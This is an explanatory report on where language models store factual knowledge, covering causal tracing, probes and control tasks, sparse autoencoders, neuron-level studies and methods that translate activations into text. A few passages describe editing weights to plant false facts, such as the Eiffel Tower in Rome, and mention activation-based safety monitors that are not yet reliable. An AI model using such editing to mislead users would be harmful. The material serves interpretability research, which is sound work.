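# Where factual knowledge sits in language models, and how the answer depends on the test

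## Facts, transformers and three meanings of "where"

Large language models are programs that predict text, and their predictions can state facts. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", such a model continues with "Paris". The model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them, with no line that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Training put the fact there, through an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusted the numbers until the model was good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text, some of which mentioned the tower. The fact must therefore be in the numbers somehow, and since the early 2020s researchers have been trying to find out where.

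Researchers try to locate facts in models for practical reasons as well as out of curiosity. Retraining a large model is expensive, and anyone who knew where a single fact sat could correct it when it went out of date, or remove it if it was private. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, wanted both to understand how a model recalls facts and to fix its errors cheaply. Their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS that year as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, shaped much of the later work, including work that disagrees with it.

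### What counts as a fact

Researchers in this field define a fact narrowly, as a statement that links a subject to an object by a relation. They write it as a triple (s, r, o), such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To test a model for the triple, they turn the subject and relation into the start of a sentence and check whether the model's continuation matches the object. Databases such as Wikidata store facts in much the same form, so it is easy to produce thousands of tests. Meng and colleagues assembled 21,919 test records, each with a false object to teach the model, such as Rome for the Eiffel Tower.

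Much knowledge doesn't fit naturally into a triple, such as why the French built the Eiffel Tower or how to get to the top. A triple also has a direction, and a model that can say where the tower stands may still fail when given Paris and asked for the tower.

A triple is more abstract than any sentence that expresses it. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" because it has memorised that wording, and then fail to complete "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". Meng and colleagues call the rote version "saying" and reserve "knowing" for recall that still works when the wording changes. The distinction is sensible but hard to test, because the fact is supposed to be independent of wording and every test has to use some wording.

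### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If, for simplicity, we treat each word of the Eiffel Tower prompt as one token, the prompt has eight positions, from "The" to "of". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. It is tiny by present standards, but it runs on most hardware, and researchers still use it for experiments of this kind.

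Picture a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Each cell holds a vector, the hidden state at that position and layer. The model computes it from the state one layer below:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *i* is the position, *l* the layer, *a* the output of the attention block and *m* the output of the MLP, or feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions, but only forwards along the text, so the state at "of" can take in information from "Tower" but not the reverse. The MLP works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

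The MLP matters most in the debate over storage. Leaving aside some rescaling, it computes

$$\mathrm{mlp}(z) = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,z)$$

The matrix $W_{fc}$ expands the incoming vector into a longer list, the function σ damps some entries and lets others through, and $W_{proj}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Many researchers read this as a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input (the key) brings out some content (the value), but they differ on what counts as one entry in the table. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting and editing models, describes two readings. One gives each neuron its own key and value. The other treats the activity of all the neurons in a layer as a single key, which the whole of $W_{proj}$ maps to a value. On the first reading,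 a fact could sit in a handful of neurons, but on the second it is spread across a matrix, so it makes little sense to ask which neuron holds it.

The model predicts the next word using only the top state at the last position. It multiplies that vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "Paris" gets the highest probability, the model has completed the fact. The probability of an answer with several tokens, such as "South Africa", is the probability of "South" times the probability of "Africa" once "South" has been added to the text. Researchers can also apply the unembedding to a vector halfway up the stack to see which words already score highest there.

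### Parameters and activations

The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. The hidden states in the grid are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input and discards when the run ends. Only the parameters remain between runs, so they are the only place where a fact can persist.

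Activations can carry facts that the parameters lack. Suppose a user tells a model that an invented tower stands in Lyon and, in the same prompt, asks where the tower is. The model will probably answer "Lyon". During that run, the activations contain the link between tower and city, even though the parameters never stored it.

Activations and weights also call for different experiments. Meng and colleagues replaced activations in the middle of a run, which affects only that run, and changed weights, which affects every later run. After one weight change, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, it described a train journey to Rome.

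Finding a fact in a model's activations does not show which parameters produced it. The hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20 depends on the first three tokens of the prompt and on the weights of all twenty layers up to that point. Finding "Paris" in that state shows that those layers together are enough to produce it, but examining the state further will not reveal which of their weights were responsible.

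### Readable, causal, editable

"The model has the Paris fact at layer 16" can mean at least three things, and researchers have often conflated them. The word "localisation" covers all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains it as finding where knowledge is "most decodable or most causally influential", and adds that researchers who edit models often use it to mean finding the MLP blocks that store the fact.

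The weakest claim is that the fact can be read from a particular place in the model. For example, a researcher recovers "Paris" from the activations at layer 16, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. If the probe also works on examples outside its training set, the information is present in some form. This result doesn't show whether the model uses the information, or whether it is equally present in thirty other places.

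A causal claim about layer 16 is that its activations affect the answer, and supporting it requires intervening on the model. In causal tracing, for example, the researcher corrupts the subject of the prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores single hidden states to see which ones bring it back. If restoring a state recovers "Paris", that state was sufficient in the corrupted run, but this doesn't show that it was necessary. To test that, the researcher would have to disable the state in an uncorrupted run, where the network might still reach the answer by another route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

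Saying that the fact is editable at layer 16 means that changing parameters in that layer alone can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the prompt is reworded, while it still places the Louvre in Paris. A successful edit doesn't show that layer 16 held the original fact, because the new signal from that layer might override a fact stored elsewhere.

The three meanings of "where" could give different answers for the Eiffel Tower without contradicting each other. Suppose that MLPs in the lower layers, at the position of "Tower", add something about the tower's location to the residual stream, and that attention later carries it to "of". A simple reader might detect "Paris" only in the top layers at "of", just before the model outputs the word. Restoring a lower-layer state at "Tower" might bring the answer back, because everything later depends on it. An edit might work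 in a middle layer that had little to do with the original fact, as long as its output reaches "of" in time.

Different methods can suggest different layers for the same fact. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and applied the unembedding at each layer. The first hint of South Africa came at layer 39, where "Cape", presumably the start of Cape Town, ranked eighth. "South" ranked first three layers later. A causal trace for the same fact pointed to layer 7. They then edited the weights at layer 17, the default in their software, and the model answered "Germany". Editing at layer 7 had much the same effect. This is one prompt in one small model, and the unembedding is a crude way to read a layer's contents, so a trained probe might well have found South Africa at an earlier layer.

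On a larger scale, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that causal tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer would be best to edit. That may not hold for every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, causal scores and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, causal scores dropped after the early-to-middle layers while edits kept working over a much wider range, and the correlation was 0.33. Whether the layers with high causal scores are also the ones where edits work apparently has to be measured for each model.

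There is more agreement at a coarser level. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that many studies have linked factual knowledge to the feed-forward blocks. It also notes that the circuits involved typically span many layers and that the usual localisation methods often have low precision.

### The evaluator

Each of these claims depends on a test. Before researchers can report that restoring a state "brought the answer back", or that an edit "replaced the fact", they must decide what counts as the model giving the answer. In this report, "evaluator" means the whole procedure for deciding whether a model has a fact. Its four parts are the elicitation, the reader, the scoring rule and the threshold.

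Elicitation is whatever draws the fact out: the wording of the prompt, any context that comes with it, and any room to reason before answering. Wording alone can change where a fact appears to be. When Benz and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, they got layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The model predicted "Paris" each time. They tried only a few facts, and the traces tended to fall in the same broad region, so the result is stronger evidence against assigning a fact to one layer than against causal tracing in general.

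The reader determines whether the evaluator examines the text the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or its activations through a probe. If the evaluator examines text, the result also depends on how the model generates it. Some tests of edited models use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct tokens as the answer goes along, whatever the model would have written. If the answer is "South Africa", the model is given "South" before it has to produce "Africa". In ordinary generation, an early mistake can lead to further errors. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two approaches, and every editing method it tested did worse in ordinary generation than with teacher forcing.

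A scoring rule compares what the reader delivers with a reference answer. In an example from *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), a model was asked what the Washington Square Arch consists of and answered "marble". Strict matching marked this wrong because the reference answer was "Tuckahoe marble". The paper kept strict matching rather than adopting a more lenient rule, and changed the reader by restricting the model's output to names that a database lists for the relation in question. With its parameters unchanged, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, then gained 7.4% in F1, a standard measure of accuracy, on one set of questions and 5.3% on another.

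Finally, a test needs a threshold for how well the model must do to count as having the fact. A single correct completion is a low threshold. *Inside-Out* (2025) sets a higher one, under which a model fully knows a fact if it rates every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. For example, a model that accepts "NYC" as the location of the Empire State Building should also accept "New York City".

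Two evaluators can disagree about whether the same model knows a fact. One uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and passes the model if the most probable next token is "Paris". The other uses twenty wordings and passes the model only if "Paris" is more probable than "Rome" in every one. A model can pass the easier test and fail the harder one without any change to its weights. A researcher who relies on the easier test and looks for the fact inside that model will find something, because some part of the network does produce "Paris" after that prompt, but by the harder test the model doesn't contain the fact.

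## Facts that can be read from a model's activations

The probe researchers most often use to read facts from activations is a linear classifier, about the simplest kind that can take a hidden state as input. Suppose they want to know where in GPT-2 XL to find the information that a landmark is in Paris.

They start by collecting activations. They feed the model the names of a thousand landmarks, one at a time, and save the hidden state at the last token of each name in all 48 layers. Then they label the landmarks, 1 for those in Paris and 0 for the rest. For each layer they fit a logistic classifier, which turns a hidden state *h* into a probability:

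$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector *w* has 1,600 entries, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a single number. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the Paris landmarks and close to 0 for the others, while the language model's weights stay fixed. To cover many cities at once, the researchers give each city its own *w* and *b* and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

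Researchers might fit the probe on 800 of the landmarks and test it on the other 200. If the Eiffel Tower is among the 200, the probe can't have memorised its label. The researchers also need to know how accurate a blind guess would be. If one landmark in ten is in Paris, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

Finally, researchers compare layers. A linear probe might predict the city well from layer 20 but do no better than guessing from layer 12. A more flexible probe might still find the city at layer 12, because a layer can hold information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations picks out.

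### What the probe may have learned by itself

High accuracy is harder to interpret when the probe is more flexible. If a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, whether or not the model has computed anything useful for that task. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned from its labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing probes on a control task as well as the real one. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of a transformer. The control task used the same 45 labels but assigned one at random to each distinct word, so "dog" might be number 17 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts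 them must identify each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5. Its extra flexibility went almost entirely into memorising the random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

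Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both tasks.

Other researchers have objected to the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed label in the control task, so the ideal solution is to memorise the labels, unlike in the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concluded that success on random labels may not come entirely from the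 probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, a measure that also includes the effort of learning the task.

In a control task with random labels, a probe can only succeed on words it saw in training. If the test landmarks are all new, every probe scores at chance on it and so looks selective. But a probe could still use a shortcut, such as learning that French-sounding names go with Paris, and place the Tour Montparnasse correctly even if the model has never learned where it is. A control that detects memorisation will miss this kind of shortcut, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property.

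A control should rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce a successful patch. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still outscored the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For landmarks, a comparable control would shuffle cities among landmarks whose names sound equally French.

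### Invented people

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a unique name and a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose these details at random, except that the employer determined the place of work, so a person's name gave no clue to any of them. Each person got a six-sentence biography, with about 50 possible templates for each sentence. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and worked at Meta Platforms.

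They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The main model had the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. When trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, it learned to recite the text almost perfectly and predicted the first token of the attributes correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. When trained on five biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly.

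Most of that 9.7% came from birth dates, which the model got right a third of the time. The birth date always came straight after the name, so Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that the order of the text contributed to the failure. To test this, they fed biographies to the trained model and placed a probe, a linear classifier, on its last layer at the position just before each attribute. They call the probe "nearly" linear because they also let it make a small adjustment to the model's input embeddings.

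In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe's accuracy on the employer stayed around 2%, close to the 1.5% that guessing would give, until it jumped to nearly 100% at the token immediately before the employer's name. The model seems to have tied the employer to all the preceding details together, so that it could produce "Meta Platforms" after the right birth date, university and major but not from the person's name alone. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe read all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy just before the first of them appeared in the text.

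Intermediate amounts of variety gave intermediate accuracy on the questions, 41% with five wordings in a fixed order and 70% with one wording in five different orders. The accuracy of a second probe, which was given only the person's full name, closely tracked accuracy on the questions across the training sets. This also held for a model that reads text in both directions, like BERT.

These experiments avoid both problems with ordinary probing. The attributes are random, so the probe can't predict an employer from the sound of a name. The model trained on single biographies serves as a control. The same kind of probe fails on that model with the same names and labels, so the probe alone can't explain the success on the other model.

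"Where" means a token position here, since the probes read only the last layer. The experiments can't be used to identify which layer's weights hold Anya's employer, but they show that a model can store a fact well enough to recite it without making it available at the subject's name. Not every fact needs varied wording, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even with single biographies. Adding 100,000 other people with varied biographies raised accuracy on people whose own texts stayed the same from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models are tiny and the biographies formulaic, but later researchers have found the set-up useful. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted it because no fact in it follows from another, which separates recall from reasoning, and likewise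 treats varied text as crucial.

### Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

Researchers can't control how often or in how many wordings a fact appears in ordinary training text, but they can test whether the hidden state at a name reveals how much knowledge the model contains about the named entity. Gottesman and Geva built a probe called KEEN for this purpose in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024).

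They gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They then took the hidden states at the name's last token from three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way up the model (layers 35 to 37 in GPT-2 XL). They rescaled the three vectors, averaged them and applied the formula from the landmark example without the constant *b*. The probe had to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model would answer correctly, instead of a yes-or-no label. Pythia 12B, an open model, correctly answered 67% of twelve questions about George Washington.

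The data covered 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and the probe was tested on entities that were not in its training data. Across six models, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. An entity's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, gave correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe was not just detecting popularity. Probes on the outputs of the last attention or MLP block also did somewhat worse.

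A correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation between entities unexplained. The probe also does not show which facts the model has, unlike probes that rank the candidate answers to a particular question. It might give Napoleon a high score, but that score would not show whether the model knows where he was born.

The labels for Gottesman and Geva's probe also come from a lenient test, which counted a question as answered if the model gave any accepted form of the answer in response to at least one wording. Still, the probe's scores track changes in the model. After Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the scores for those entities rose, while the scores for other entities tended to fall.

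### Neurons, directions and features

All these probes use the whole hidden-state vector. The *w* in the formula is also a vector, so it defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state extends along it. When a linear probe detects "Paris" along a single direction, that result is partly a product of the method, because the probe can only detect information along a single direction. The same information may look scattered to a researcher who examines one neuron at a time.

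Researchers have long considered single neurons poor units of meaning because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as an overlapping combination of neurons. If so, researchers need to recover those combinations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. Its encoder expands a model's activation vector into a longer list,

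$$f(h) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

where the function JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few entries that are left. These entries are the features, and the hope is that each stands for one recognisable thing.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared how features and neurons represent facts in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each fact, they set the strongly active units to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. To score interpretability, they had another language model predict when each unit would be active, then correlated the predictions with the unit's real activity.

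| Units | Share of answer probability lost (2B / 9B) | Interpretability score (2B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP's neurons | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.64 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Neurons | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.13 |

Removing one feature of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the answer's probability by about 0.6, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron did. A fact therefore seems to sit in very few places when measured by features, but not when measured by neurons.

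The top row makes features look better than they are, because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers, while a neuron contributes to only one layer. Comparing the second row with the last is fairer, and features still do better. But the autoencoders had four times as many features as the layer had neurons, so each feature could be more specialised. Chen and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries split features into finer ones within the same regions. The number of features a fact occupies therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

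Critics also doubt how well learned dictionaries describe the original model. Bushnaq (2024) observed in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate relied on extrapolation and came from a forum comment about the autoencoders of the time. It is still relevant to the comparison because Chen and colleagues removed features by putting a reconstructed activation into the model, and the reconstruction may have caused part of the damage.

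In autumn 2026 several researchers went further and argued that neurons had been interpretable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, much of which came from an image model with architectural flaws. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), describes neurons as sparse units whose behaviour people can summarise briefly and predict. In the model they tested for sparsity, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts active for each token raised the prediction error by 2.9%.

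*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a small share of a very large network can still be too many for anyone to read.

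*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

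A fact can be spread over many neurons and still be read from them. This weakens the old argument that researchers must train a dictionary before they can read anything. However, in a companion study of harmful text, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected such text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

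### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only the information its labels cover. Other methods turn activations into words without requiring the researcher to choose labels in advance. The crudest applies the model's unembedding to activations from a middle layer. The Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic's interpretability team, uses the average effect of changes at a layer on later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt this average. Their improved version removes the worst of this noise and filters out spurious words.

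More ambitious methods use a second language model as a translator. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state from the target model into the translator's run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) gives the translator the activations for the whole input and trains it to answer questions about them. The answers are readable, but the translator also has extensive knowledge of its own, so it can answer "Paris" even if a hidden state encodes only that the text mentions the Eiffel Tower.

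Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether these translations reflect the target model's knowledge or the translator's. They began with facts from earlier tests of the methods, such as the currency of the United States, and used copies of Llama 3.1 8B as both target and translator. LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model, given the original text and the question but no activations, also got 64%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A translator could therefore pass these tests by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

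Li and colleagues trained the target model, but not the translator, on facts about invented people to separate the two sources of knowledge. When the facts matched what a name might suggest, LIT got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. In a third version the attributes were invented too, and both methods scored zero on every attribute, although a separate check confirmed that the target model had learned them.

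A reverse test paired a translator that had learned about the invented people with a target that hadn't. A faithful translation should have contained none of the facts, but LIT named the right attribute in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Patchscopes had an advantage because it produces many answers and gets credit if any is correct. Even so, both methods can report facts that the target model doesn't have.

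A linear probe is much less prone to this error because it starts with no knowledge of the world. Li and colleagues trained one on the target model's activations for invented people, and it was right between 18% and 38% of the time on people it had not seen. That is low for attributes with at most ten possible answers each, but any accuracy above chance probably came from the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that trains one copy of the target model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilding serves as a check, because a description that leaves out something important should produce a poor reconstruction. In three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during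 training, and Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

The check is also weaker for locating facts than for identifying what a model is processing, because both copies start with the target's knowledge. If the description includes "Eiffel Tower", the second copy may be able to fill in Paris. If it includes "Paris", the first copy may have added the city itself. In either case, the model as a whole probably stores the tower's location, but the check doesn't establish that the activation at that layer contained it.

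*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team considers translating activations into text a tractable approach. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that do this, but the team considers them too unreliable, for now, to serve as a main line of defence.

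### Readable and used

Even a selective probe that uses no shortcuts can find "Paris" in the activations when the model doesn't use it. For example, the model might compute the city while completing "The Eiffel Tower is painted", even though the next word doesn't depend on the city.

A model can also produce a fact that a probe could not read from its activations earlier in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography per person. These models used information stored in their weights to produce the right employer at the right point, although a probe could find no trace of the employer a few words earlier, at the person's name.

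Some researchers define information relative to whatever extracts it. This definition makes clear what a probe measures, but not whether later layers read the hidden state in the same way. Gottesman and Geva found that their probe's score for an entity fell as the model hedged on more of the questions about it. The direction the probe reads might influence hedging, or something else might drive both the score and the hedging. To find out, one would have to change the hidden state along that direction and check whether the model hedges more or less.

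## Parts of the network that causally carry an answer

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and see whether its answer changes. The usual technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Meng and colleagues adapted it to study facts, calling their version causal tracing, and their results on GPT-2 XL became the standard account of how a model recalls a fact. Other researchers have since varied the way the prompt is corrupted, the measure of the effect, the prompt's wording and the model, and some parts of the account have held up better than others.

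### Causal tracing run by run

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher changes nothing and saves the hidden state at every position and layer.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as soon as the model has produced them, and leaves the other words intact. The noise has three times the spread of the model's token vectors in ordinary text. The model can still use the other words to predict a place with a downtown, but it has lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

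The restored run starts with the same noise. At one position and layer, the researcher replaces the corrupted hidden state with the one from the clean run, then lets the model finish. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that one state carried enough information to bring the answer back. Repeating this for every position and layer maps which states can restore the answer.

Let *P(o)* be the probability of the correct object in the clean run and *P\*(o)* its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) is the damage that the noise does, and the indirect effect (IE) of a state is the part that restoring this state repairs:

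$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\mathrm{restored}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged the total and indirect effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, with ten samples of noise for each fact. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points, allowing for rounding. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at the last token of the subject raised the probability to 15.0%, an indirect effect of 6.6 points, or about 35% of the total effect.

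| What the researchers restored | Where | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The strong effects fall in two regions, which Meng and colleagues call the early site and the late site. The late site is in the upper layers at the end of the prompt. A strong effect there is expected, because the model's prediction is computed from the top state at that position, and restoring that state alone repairs all the damage. For the same reason, the indirect effects of different states overlap and don't add up to the total effect. The early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, was a new discovery.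 MLPs contribute most to the effect at the early site, while attention contributes most at the late site.

Meng and colleagues also tested what the MLPs contribute at the early site. A hidden state in a low layer might matter only because MLPs in higher layers respond to it, so the researchers restored the state while holding the later MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way made no such difference. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem essential for getting from the name to the answer.

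Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these results that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

The results vary from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each fact, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the probability of the correct answer to 19.5% on average, more than with any fixed layer. Part of that gain comes from taking the highest of many noisy values, but the decisive token also differed between facts. It was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player, "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Madame" for where Madame de Montesson died. In a prompt about a musician's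 instrument, the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to guess the piano. Causal tracing locates whatever drives a correct answer, whether or not the model had memorised the fact. A French title is a fair clue to a death in France, so some of the causal traces may show where the model makes an educated guess.

### Knowledge neurons

Another line of work looked for something much smaller than a run of ten MLPs. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed a way to find the individual MLP neurons that express a fact. They worked with models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, and scored each neuron at the position of that word:

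$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value on the prompt and *P* is the probability of the correct answer. The formula adds up the changes in *P* as the neuron's value rises from zero to $\bar{w}$ in tiny steps. If nothing else in the layer changes, the sum equals *P* with the neuron at its normal value minus *P* with the neuron at zero. For example, if "Ottawa" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 when a certain neuron is at zero, that neuron scores 0.08. Neurons that score above a threshold are candidates, and those that keep appearing across different wordings of a fact are its knowledge neurons.

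Dai and colleagues traced facts to between two and five neurons each, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer but had little effect on other words. The drop is weak evidence, because the score they used selects neurons that have this effect. The small effect on other words is more informative.

Dai and colleagues' finding in the top layers of BERT seems to contradict Meng and colleagues' finding in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. However, the two studies examined different positions in the text as well as different models. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the position of the missing word, where the model produces the answer, so they could not have found an early site at the subject's name.

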